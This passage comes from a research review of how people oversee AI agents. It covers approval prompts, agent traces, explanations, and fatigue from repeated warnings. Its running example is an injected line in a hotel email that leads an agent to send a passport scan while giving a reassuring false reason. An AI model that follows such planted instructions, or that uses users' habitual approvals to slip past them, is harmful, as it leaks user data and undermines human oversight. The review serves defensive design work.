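The paper reports its group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 people in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. If the second set is right, each scenario result for the alert is based on about 20 people. The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks rather than of people, because the paper elsewhere classes 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack.

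Every task included an attack, so the study cannot show how often people would have called a normal output questionable. Some of the 8.6% may have been suspicious without noticing anything specific. But people could hardly have noticed some of the attacks from the output alone, such as a fare that was $10 too high. The low rates therefore reflect how well the attacks were hidden as well as how closely people were looking.

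Li and colleagues conclude that effective warnings have to interrupt. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because a reminder that didn't interrupt participants did almost as well as the alert (20.0% against 25.0%), and chance could explain the difference. They also claim that technical experts are more vulnerable. With the opening notice, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%, but chance could explain that difference too.

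People who missed the attack often trusted AI systems more after seeing the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as evidence that somebody was protecting them.

Nobody in this study had to approve the harmful action before it happened, so the results show how rarely people become suspicious on their own, not how often they would have refused if asked.

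### Watching an agent on a manipulative page

Some products let the user watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of supervision on web pages with dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as boxes that are already ticked, confusingly worded questions, and false claims that an offer is about to end. Dark patterns raise a problem similar to that of injected instructions, because the user has to notice that the page is steering the agent away from what she wants. They differ from injected instructions in that they target human shoppers and contain no orders for an AI.

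The study had 22 participants and 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern. Every participant did eight of the tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser and had done best in the researchers' earlier tests. The researchers showed participants recordings of the agent to avoid delays and differences between runs. Participants could pause the video, signal approval by letting it play, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

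Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their detailed results, people did better when supervising in only ten. They did equally well in four, where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and worse in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

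The comparison also mixes the supervisor's contribution with the agent's. In the earlier tests, Operator worked on the same 16 tasks without a supervisor, avoiding the manipulation in 11 and stopping to ask for confirmation in the other five. In those 11, supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 90.9% of the time, but a supervisor could achieve that by letting the video play. The other five tasks are better evidence of what the supervisors contributed.

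| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Information that is easy to overlook | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors did better in four of these five tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm, and otherwise tended to accept its actions. This supports asking for confirmation at the right moment. But in three of the five tasks, half or more of them still went along with the manipulation.

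People also avoided some manipulations without recognising them. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Users might catch an injected action in the same way. In the mail example, a user who saw the agent open her documents folder could stop it without knowing anything about the hotel's message.

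When people supervised the agent, however, their attention narrowed to whatever it was doing. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A user who looks only where the agent looks will not find anything that a planted line has made it leave out, such as the bank's fraud alert.

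The screen did little to explain the agent's choices. It showed the agent's plan as text on one side and its live actions on the other, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues propose marking on the page itself what the agent had read, which options it had considered and which warning signs it had found. They did not test this design, so the study does not show whether explaining the agent's choices would have made supervisors more vigilant.

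### Approving actions outside the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to judge actions initiated by an agent rather than an attacker. They supervised the agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

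The approval prompts resembled the exact-arguments screen in the ledger study. They described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but did not show where the idea for it had come from. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, spending an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

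This 40.3% is close to the 43.3% that Hossain and colleagues found for exact arguments, but the two figures measure different things. An injected action serves an attacker, while Yan counts an unrequested action as a failure because the task did not call for it, even though the user may be happy to have it. Some participants may have read the prompt carefully, understood that they had not asked for the action, and liked it anyway.

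The results for individual actions fit this explanation. People who had to decide on every action approved the agent's call to the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time and a public post about the user's travels 20.6% of the time. They approved each of the other five actions, including deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages, between 32% and 35% of the time. People seem to have considered whether an action was useful or intrusive at least as much as whether they had requested it.

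Another group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not make people stricter. When the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

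Some of this increase arose because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so only the others answered them. But even with the automatic refusals included, 60.4% of the actions outside the task went ahead, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to decide on everything. If the number of prompts were the main reason for careless approval, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. However, the comparison is not fully randomized, because Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. People in that group may also have felt that their rules already protected them, though they rated their control no higher than the other groups did.

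An attacker could exploit people's willingness to approve whatever looks helpful. "Confirm the booking with the hotel" sounds much like "call the airport to confirm the flight", and in the mail example it could describe an email with a passport scan attached. Prompts like Yan's would show the user the attachment and the recipient, but not that the request for the scan came from the hotel's message. None of the four experiments isolates the effect of showing users where a request came from. The ledger study comes closest, because its two richer screens let reviewers trace a file back to its sources, but both screens included this feature and neither singled out the instruction that had prompted the agent to act.

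## Experiments on explanations that raise confidence without accuracy

Reading an explanation can leave a user worse off than ignoring it. If the agent states that it is sending the passport scan to complete a hotel check-in, a user who had doubts about the email may drop them. Researchers first studied this false reassurance with AI tools that gave advice, and two 2026 studies later looked at people reviewing an agent's work. None of these experiments included an attacker, so the errors were either the AI's own or planted by the researchers.

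### A clearer record of what the agent did

Agents that browse the web often show a trace, a record of their steps, reasoning and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a browser and can run code.

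In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and found the standard trace long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were right.

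| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see, but it can hide a mistake in how the agent carried out a step. A hijacked agent's plan, such as reading the mail, finding the document and completing the check-in, can also look sensible.

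For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
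| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The paper does not list the counts in the second row, but they follow from its percentages and averages. Participants caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose only because they accepted two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

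Their confidence changed more. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure when it was wrong, so their doubts were a useful sign of error. With the new display, they were about equally sure either way. The study was small. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence after missed errors runs from almost no effect to a very large one, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

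Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had filled in the list by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met still got a tick. A product that built its checklist from the trace would repeat such errors, and an attacker who injected instructions could influence what the agent recorded. The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger is safer in this respect because it works from a log of the actual tool calls.

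### Checking the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a "silent" defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

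Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Their confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in code that still had the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed more defects in the second round (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence predicted their success no better than before.

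To describe this gap, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. The study measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running extra tests or questioning the agent.
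- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came from reading and editing the code directly.

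A check can miss an error, as in one task where the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

A careful user could make the same kind of mistake with the passport email. She might check that passport.pdf is the right scan, compare the recipient's address with the one in the hotel's message, and confirm the dates of her stay. Everything would match, because the planted line supplied the address and the booking is real. She would feel sure without having compared the email with her own request, which was only for a summary.

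Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful than ratings of confidence. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. Participants also spent more time on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

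Experience helped too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. A user can therefore be unable to evaluate an agent's work without feeling any less certain about it.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary what the agent told people, so the study cannot show whether its explanations caused the confidence, which may have come from passing tests alone. They also measured success more strictly than an approval prompt would require, because a user can deny a suspicious email without knowing how to repair anything.

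### Earlier experiments with AI advice

The effect of the explanation itself is easier to isolate when an AI only gives advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed the study in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions), so blindly following the AI was not the best strategy.

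Participants who had the AI's help all saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, gave a short written argument. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate with them.

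Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. The researchers also showed people evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

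If people accept explained advice too readily, one remedy is to make them think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The "cognitive forcing" designs made people either decide before seeing the advice and then revise, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

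| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced the harm from wrong advice without lowering their overall performance, but they still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a delay or a button. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the results cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

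People did better on questions with wrong advice when they used designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its approval prompt by user preference might therefore choose one that protected users poorly. For an agent, a forcing design could ask the user which outgoing emails she expects before showing her the one awaiting approval. None of these studies tested such a prompt.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This supports showing users the text behind an action as well as a reason for it. However, a source in the experiment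 was evidence of whether an answer was true, while the hotel's message would show the user who had asked for her passport.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier experiments often found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected gain, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

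Five studies with 731 people in total tested the account. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, where finding the way out without help takes much longer. The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right…") did not help, presumably because following the list took too much effort. In another test, with only 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

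Anyone who followed the path in these explanations would always find the AI's mistake. An agent's stated reason doesn't guarantee this, because a hijacked agent can give a reason with no visible flaw. The maze results therefore support explanations that a user can quickly test against something she knows, but not fluent reasons in general.

### Whether the passport email is worth checking

A simple version of the cost-benefit account is that the user checks an action when

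p × d × L > c

In this formula, p is her estimate of the probability that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the check would reveal the harm, L is the loss she would avoid, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose she thinks that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that dealing with a leaked passport would take three hours, or 10,800 seconds. A perfect check would then save her an average of 10.8 seconds per action. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

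| Check | Time it takes | Chance of revealing the attack | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's reason ("Completing the check-in for your upcoming stay") | 3 s | 5% | 0.5 s |
| Search the mailbox for the cause | 60 s | 90% | 9.7 s |
| Follow a link to the hotel's sentence asking for the scan | 5 s | 90% | 9.7 s |

Only the link is worth her time, because it takes her straight to the point where something is wrong, as the highlighted path does in the maze. She can read the fluent reason quickly but learns almost nothing from it, and finding the cause by searching the mailbox takes too long.

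The advantage depends on accurate attribution. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the better method ranked the labelled cause of an unsafe action first 54% of the time. At that rate, the link would reveal the attack about 49% of the time and save her 5.3 seconds on average, barely more than the five it takes. The 90% is also optimistic, since she might take the hotel's request as genuine.

A fluent reason beside the link could remove the benefit. If it reassured her enough to halve her estimate of p, she would expect even a perfectly accurate link to save only 4.9 seconds, and she would no longer open it. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Kim, Vaughan and Liao suggest that explanations can have this effect, though they measured reliance on advice, not whether people opened links. This is another reason to leave the agent's own text off the approval card.

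The account is better at explaining when people check than whether their checks work. Participants in the coding study often made an effort and still missed the defect. In the formula, they overestimated d. A user who compares the recipient's address with the hotel's message may likewise think she has a good chance of catching an attack, but that check cannot reveal this attack.

### Telling this choice apart from fatigue

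The cost-benefit account and explanation fatigue both predict that a user will check less after hundreds of harmless actions. In the cost-benefit account, she has learned that the agent is usually right, so she thinks an attack is less likely and checking is no longer worthwhile, whereas with fatigue her attention has declined even if she thinks an attack is as likely as before.

The coding study offers some hints about whether users check less because they weigh costs and benefits or because they are fatigued. In interviews before the main experiment, people said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were short of time, or when the agent had done well so far, which fits the first explanation. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure would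 raise p, while fatigue alone would not explain why attention recovered. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and it would be odd for a single correct result to restore so much trust.

A direct test would vary the number of explanations separately from the value of checking. One group could review 20 approval prompts and another 200, with the same share of attacks in both. Everyone would then review the same final set of prompts, some of them injected, and each participant would be offered either a small or a large bonus for catching attacks. The researchers would record who opened the link to the source and who approved the harmful actions.

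If people are only weighing effort against reward, both groups should check equally often for the same bonus, and more often for the larger one. If the explanations have tired them, the group that reviewed 200 should check less often than the other group at either bonus. The researchers would also need to ask participants how likely they thought an attack was, because the longer session might have changed their estimates. Varying the appearance of the final prompts for some participants, as in experiments on habituation, would help show whether people had merely stopped noticing a familiar screen.

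The two explanations can also overlap, since tiredness may make each check feel like more effort and so raise c. In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money different maze explanations were worth to people. Researchers could use a similar method to measure how much a user would want to be paid to check one more source, before and after a long session. If that amount rose while the user's estimate of the risk stayed the same, fatigue would be the better explanation.

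## Studies of attention to repeated warnings and notices

The experiments with agents were too short to show whether people tire of explanations over weeks of use. Claims about explanation fatigue therefore usually rest on studies of older technology, such as privacy notifications, app permissions, cookie banners and browser warnings. People often ignore all of these, but sometimes for reasons other than fatigue. They may have missed the message, found it too long, or learned that it was usually a false alarm.

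### The study behind the caution of June 2025

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cautioned that users may ignore attributions that become too tedious to review, citing *Stop Annoying Me!* by Micallef, Just and colleagues (2017). In that short conference paper, Micallef and colleagues compared how people perceived privacy nudges delivered in different ways. These nudges are messages that encourage people to make better-informed privacy decisions without forcing them to. They recommend letting users decide when nudges arrive. They also advise against using sound or speech for low-priority notifications, so that people still read them but find them less annoying and intrusive.

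These findings support the claim that an agent that read every explanation aloud would probably annoy its user, which is narrower than the caution. People can still read a message that annoys them, and neither finding is about whether people read less as messages become longer or more frequent. The advice on sound and speech also concerns only low-priority messages, so it doesn't cover a request to send a stranger a passport scan.

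### Permission screens that many people never noticed

In 2011, Android phones showed the user a list of an app's permissions, such as access to contacts or location, before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users, of whom 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

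People may exaggerate their caution in a survey, so the researchers also met 25 people in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security beforehand. After each participant passed the permission page, the researchers asked what had been on it. They left out one person who had never installed an app without help.

| Attention to the permission page | People |
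|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 4 |
| Did not look, but knew the page listed them | 10 |
| Did not know the page listed them | 10 |

Four of the 24 people looked (17%), which matches the survey, but with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

Fatigue plausibly explains only a few of the others. Ten people had never paid attention to the permissions, so their attention could not have declined. Two of them had assumed that the page contained legal terms. Among the ten who knew about the permissions but did not look, three said they used to look and had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest that these three may have had warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed a permission warning. One participant said she had gradually stopped worrying about the location permission because so many of her apps requested it. That could be fatigue, but she might also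 have concluded that the request was normal.

Many people also misunderstood the warnings. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The permission to "directly call phone numbers" appeared under a larger heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect people relied on the large headings. Users could similarly misread an agent's approval card if they react to a large "untrusted" label and skip the line that explains what it refers to.

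People took some care over what they installed. In the survey, 71% had looked at reviews before their last installation, and a fifth of the coffee-shop participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

### Consent dialogs accepted by habit

People can also ignore a dialog the first time they see it because it resembles others they have learned to accept. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or the button text made clear that the choice was voluntary. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that people seem to have become so used to agreements they must accept to continue that they now accept anything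 similar without thinking.

The experiment compared versions of a dialog, so it did not show this habit forming, and the link to licence agreements is the researchers' interpretation. That interpretation fits Vance and colleagues' finding that habituation to a harmless notification carried over to a security warning that looked like it. Users could therefore approve an agent's prompt carelessly the first time they see it if it looks like a licence agreement or a cookie banner. Showing fewer prompts would not solve this, but a distinctive design might.

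Long notices can also put people off the first time they see them. *Bolder is Better* cites an experiment in which people joined a fictitious social network with a privacy policy of 7,977 words. Only 26% read any of it, and the average reading time was one minute and 14 seconds, enough to read about 350 words at a typical speed of 280 words a minute. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a set of field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website, found that people interacted more with cookie notices that offered at most two options than with more detailed ones. These results are a reason to keep an agent's explanations short, but they don't show that people pay less attention to notices as they see more of them.

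### What browser warnings show about fatigue

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides the largest body of evidence. Chrome and Firefox collected its data from consenting users in May and June 2013, covering more than 25 million warnings. It measures the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
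| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be impersonating another | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox figure for SSL warnings comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to testers of a pre-release version, while the Chrome figure comes from 16.7 million warnings. The paper's discussion gives the Firefox rate as 31.6%, which may be why later texts report different rates.

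In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. Security researchers had expected fewer to do so, partly because of laboratory studies. In one study, 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox warning on their bank's website, but more than 40% said the laboratory setting had influenced them. Some felt safe there, and others wanted to finish the task. Experiments with agents may similarly overstate how often users approve actions carelessly.

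Users' responses depended heavily on the type of warning. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. SSL warnings often appeared because a harmless website had set up its security certificate badly, and browsers usually could not distinguish this from an attack. Users may have ignored SSL warnings because they had learned that these were unreliable, which fits the cost-benefit account.

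Chrome's much higher click-through rate for SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who leaves one site after a warning and visits another nine times despite the warnings. In Firefox, she would see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, she would see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%. Chrome also completely blocked some important sites when their certificates failed. People might have been especially careful on those sites, so leaving them out of Chrome's rate could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

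Google later redesigned the warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The old design had evidently discouraged some people from heeding the warning, though the new design's novelty may explain part of the increase.

The evidence for fatigue comes from comparing three kinds of SSL error in Chrome. An "untrusted issuer" error means that the browser does not recognise the organisation that issued the site's certificate. A name mismatch means that the certificate belongs to a different web address.

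| Error | Share of SSL warnings | Click-through rate | About half clicked through within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Name mismatch | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

People clicked through the most common error fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue and recommend showing fewer warnings. However, they pooled data from all users instead of following individuals, so they could not observe anyone's attention declining. The errors also differ in how expected they are. A site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer produces the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people who used the site without a warning the day before. Akhawe and Felt also mention this explanation, and three types of error are too few to separate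 it from fatigue.

The same data more clearly support putting an explanation in the main text of a warning. Chrome named the specific error there, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between error types. Firefox left the error out of its main warning and listed it in a later dialog, where the type of error made little difference to people's decisions. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". These figures suggest that the user probably would not open a link from an approval card to the hotel's request for a passport scan, so it would be safer to quote the hotel's sentence on the card itself.

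### Following attention over time

Vance and colleagues, who ran the three-week phone study described earlier, also recorded brain activity and eye movements while people viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition but recovered at least partly between days. As in the phone study, it fell less when the warnings changed in appearance. If attention to an agent's prompts follows a similar pattern, 40 prompts in one afternoon could reduce it more than 40 spread over a month.

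For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) asked 563 people in the United States to install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with the researchers' own. For a week of ordinary browsing, half the participants saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once an hour. This difference in frequency had no significant effect on whether people accepted or rejected cookies.

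This is the most direct evidence against a simple link between frequency and careless consent, but the test was mild. Participants saw banners on an average of 22 websites during the week, and half saw them on 15 or fewer. Their choices also may not reveal how much attention they paid, since a person who always accepts cookies will do so whether or not she reads the banner. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), an earlier draft by Farronato and colleagues, also found no effect of frequency on choices but reported that people became less engaged over time.

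Before the week of ordinary browsing, the participants visited 20 websites chosen by the researchers. They closed the standard banner without making a choice 8% of the time on those sites, compared with 22% in the following week. Farronato and colleagues attribute the increase to people concentrating on their own browsing. But the ordinary browsing always came second, so some of the increase could be due to the banners people had already seen.

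About half the participants (52%) believed that closing a cookie banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. An agent that treats a closed approval prompt as permission could likewise act against the user's wishes, so closing the prompt should cancel the action.

Changing a notice's appearance does not always help. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tested whether coloured highlighting, a social cue or a timer would interrupt the habit of clicking through cookie notices. Among 167 participants, none significantly changed which buttons people clicked, though a study of that size could miss a moderate effect. The result does not necessarily contradict the phone study, because Vance and colleagues kept changing their warnings, whereas a coloured button or a timer can become familiar too.

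### Missing an attack because attacks are rare

A user can miss an injected action even if she is not tired and has not seen the screen before. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

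Most people rarely see a browser's malware warning, but when they do, it is almost always right. By contrast, an agent that asks for approval before every outgoing email prompts its user often, and nearly all the emails are harmless. The user is then searching for a rare target, like the person at the X-ray machine.

Showing fewer prompts would reduce this effect only if it selectively removed harmless ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 involves an attack. If software could safely clear 900 of the harmless prompts, the user would see one attack in 100 prompts and would have more reason to check each one. If the agent instead asked about a random tenth of its actions, attacks would be just as rare among the prompts, and most attacks would go ahead without the user seeing them.

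### Permission requests that come with a reason

The closest parallel to an agent's explanation is the short message a phone app shows to explain why it is requesting a permission. On newer versions of Android, apps request permissions while they are running, and developers decide when to ask and whether to give a reason. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,569 such requests in real apps. Only 16% came with a reason, and about half of those reasons were only that the app needed the permission.

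They then ran an experiment with 473 people recruited online. Each person used interactive mock-ups of four apps and had a goal in each, such as holding a conference call. The permission request appeared either when the app opened or when it needed the permission, and with or without a reason. Every reason began "This app requires access to your…" and gave a realistic purpose. The participants then said whether they would grant the permission.

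Elbitar and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of granting a request are the probability of granting it divided by the probability of refusing it. Giving a reason multiplied these odds by 2.73, and asking at the moment of need multiplied them by 1.48. For requests made when the app opened, without a reason, the predicted grant rate was 74%, or odds of about 2.85. Adding a reason raises the odds to 2.85 × 2.73 ≈ 7.8, or a probability of about 89%. The table shows all four combinations. The paper states the lowest and highest figures, and the other two are calculated from the odds ratios.

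| When the app asked | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| When it opened | 74% | About 89% |
| When it needed the permission | About 81% | 92% |

People who saw a reason also felt better informed and understood the purpose of the request better. But when the researchers asked them to recall the reason, only 49% of the answers were correct, and 45% were unrelated to it. Reasons still increased approval when the researchers analysed only people who had recalled at least one correctly. They did not report a separate result for people who recalled none, so it is unclear whether a reason reassures people who have barely read it.

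The app's developer writes the reason, but 37% of participants thought it came from the phone's operating system. This mistake would be dangerous with an agent, because a user might think a hijacked agent's explanation came from the software that is supposed to check the agent. Elbitar and colleagues recommend naming the app beside its reason. An approval card could similarly name the agent as the author of its explanation, though that would not help a user who trusts the agent.

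All the reasons in the experiment were plausible and gave a genuine purpose, so the higher approval rate may reflect good decisions. The study does not show whether people would have noticed a misleading reason. "Completing the check-in for your upcoming stay" has the same form as these reasons and appears when the agent is about to send the passport. This combination of reason and timing got the most approvals in the experiment. The participants knew the study was about permissions and were not giving up any real data, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real phones, let alone to agents.

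### From warnings to agents

Agents may ask for attention far more often than the systems in these studies did. In the Chrome data, browsers that displayed any SSL warnings averaged 3.7 in about a month, while the agent in Yan's experiment made 18 requests in one simulated day. If people tire of a few warnings a month, they may tire of an agent's requests much faster, but the browser data cannot show how fast. Approval logs from coding agents are better evidence because those agents can ask many times within a single task.

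An agent's explanations also vary more in content than cookie banners do. Cookie banners are worded much the same on every website, so a person who skips one misses little, but one explanation might mention a calendar entry and the next a passport. This variety could hold a user's attention, as the changing phone warnings did, if the user notices it. The phone warnings changed visibly, while an agent's explanations may differ only in a few words inside an identical box, so a user would have to read the text to see the change.

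Judging by the privacy policy experiment, longer explanations would probably lose readers, but the participants had little reason to care about an invented social network's policy. Someone who has asked an agent to handle her mail has more at stake and knows more about the subject. She can recognise that a passport has nothing to do with a summary, whereas most people cannot judge whether to trust a certificate issuer. But she also wants the agent to finish, and an explanation that presents the passport email as part of her task gives her a reason to let it continue.

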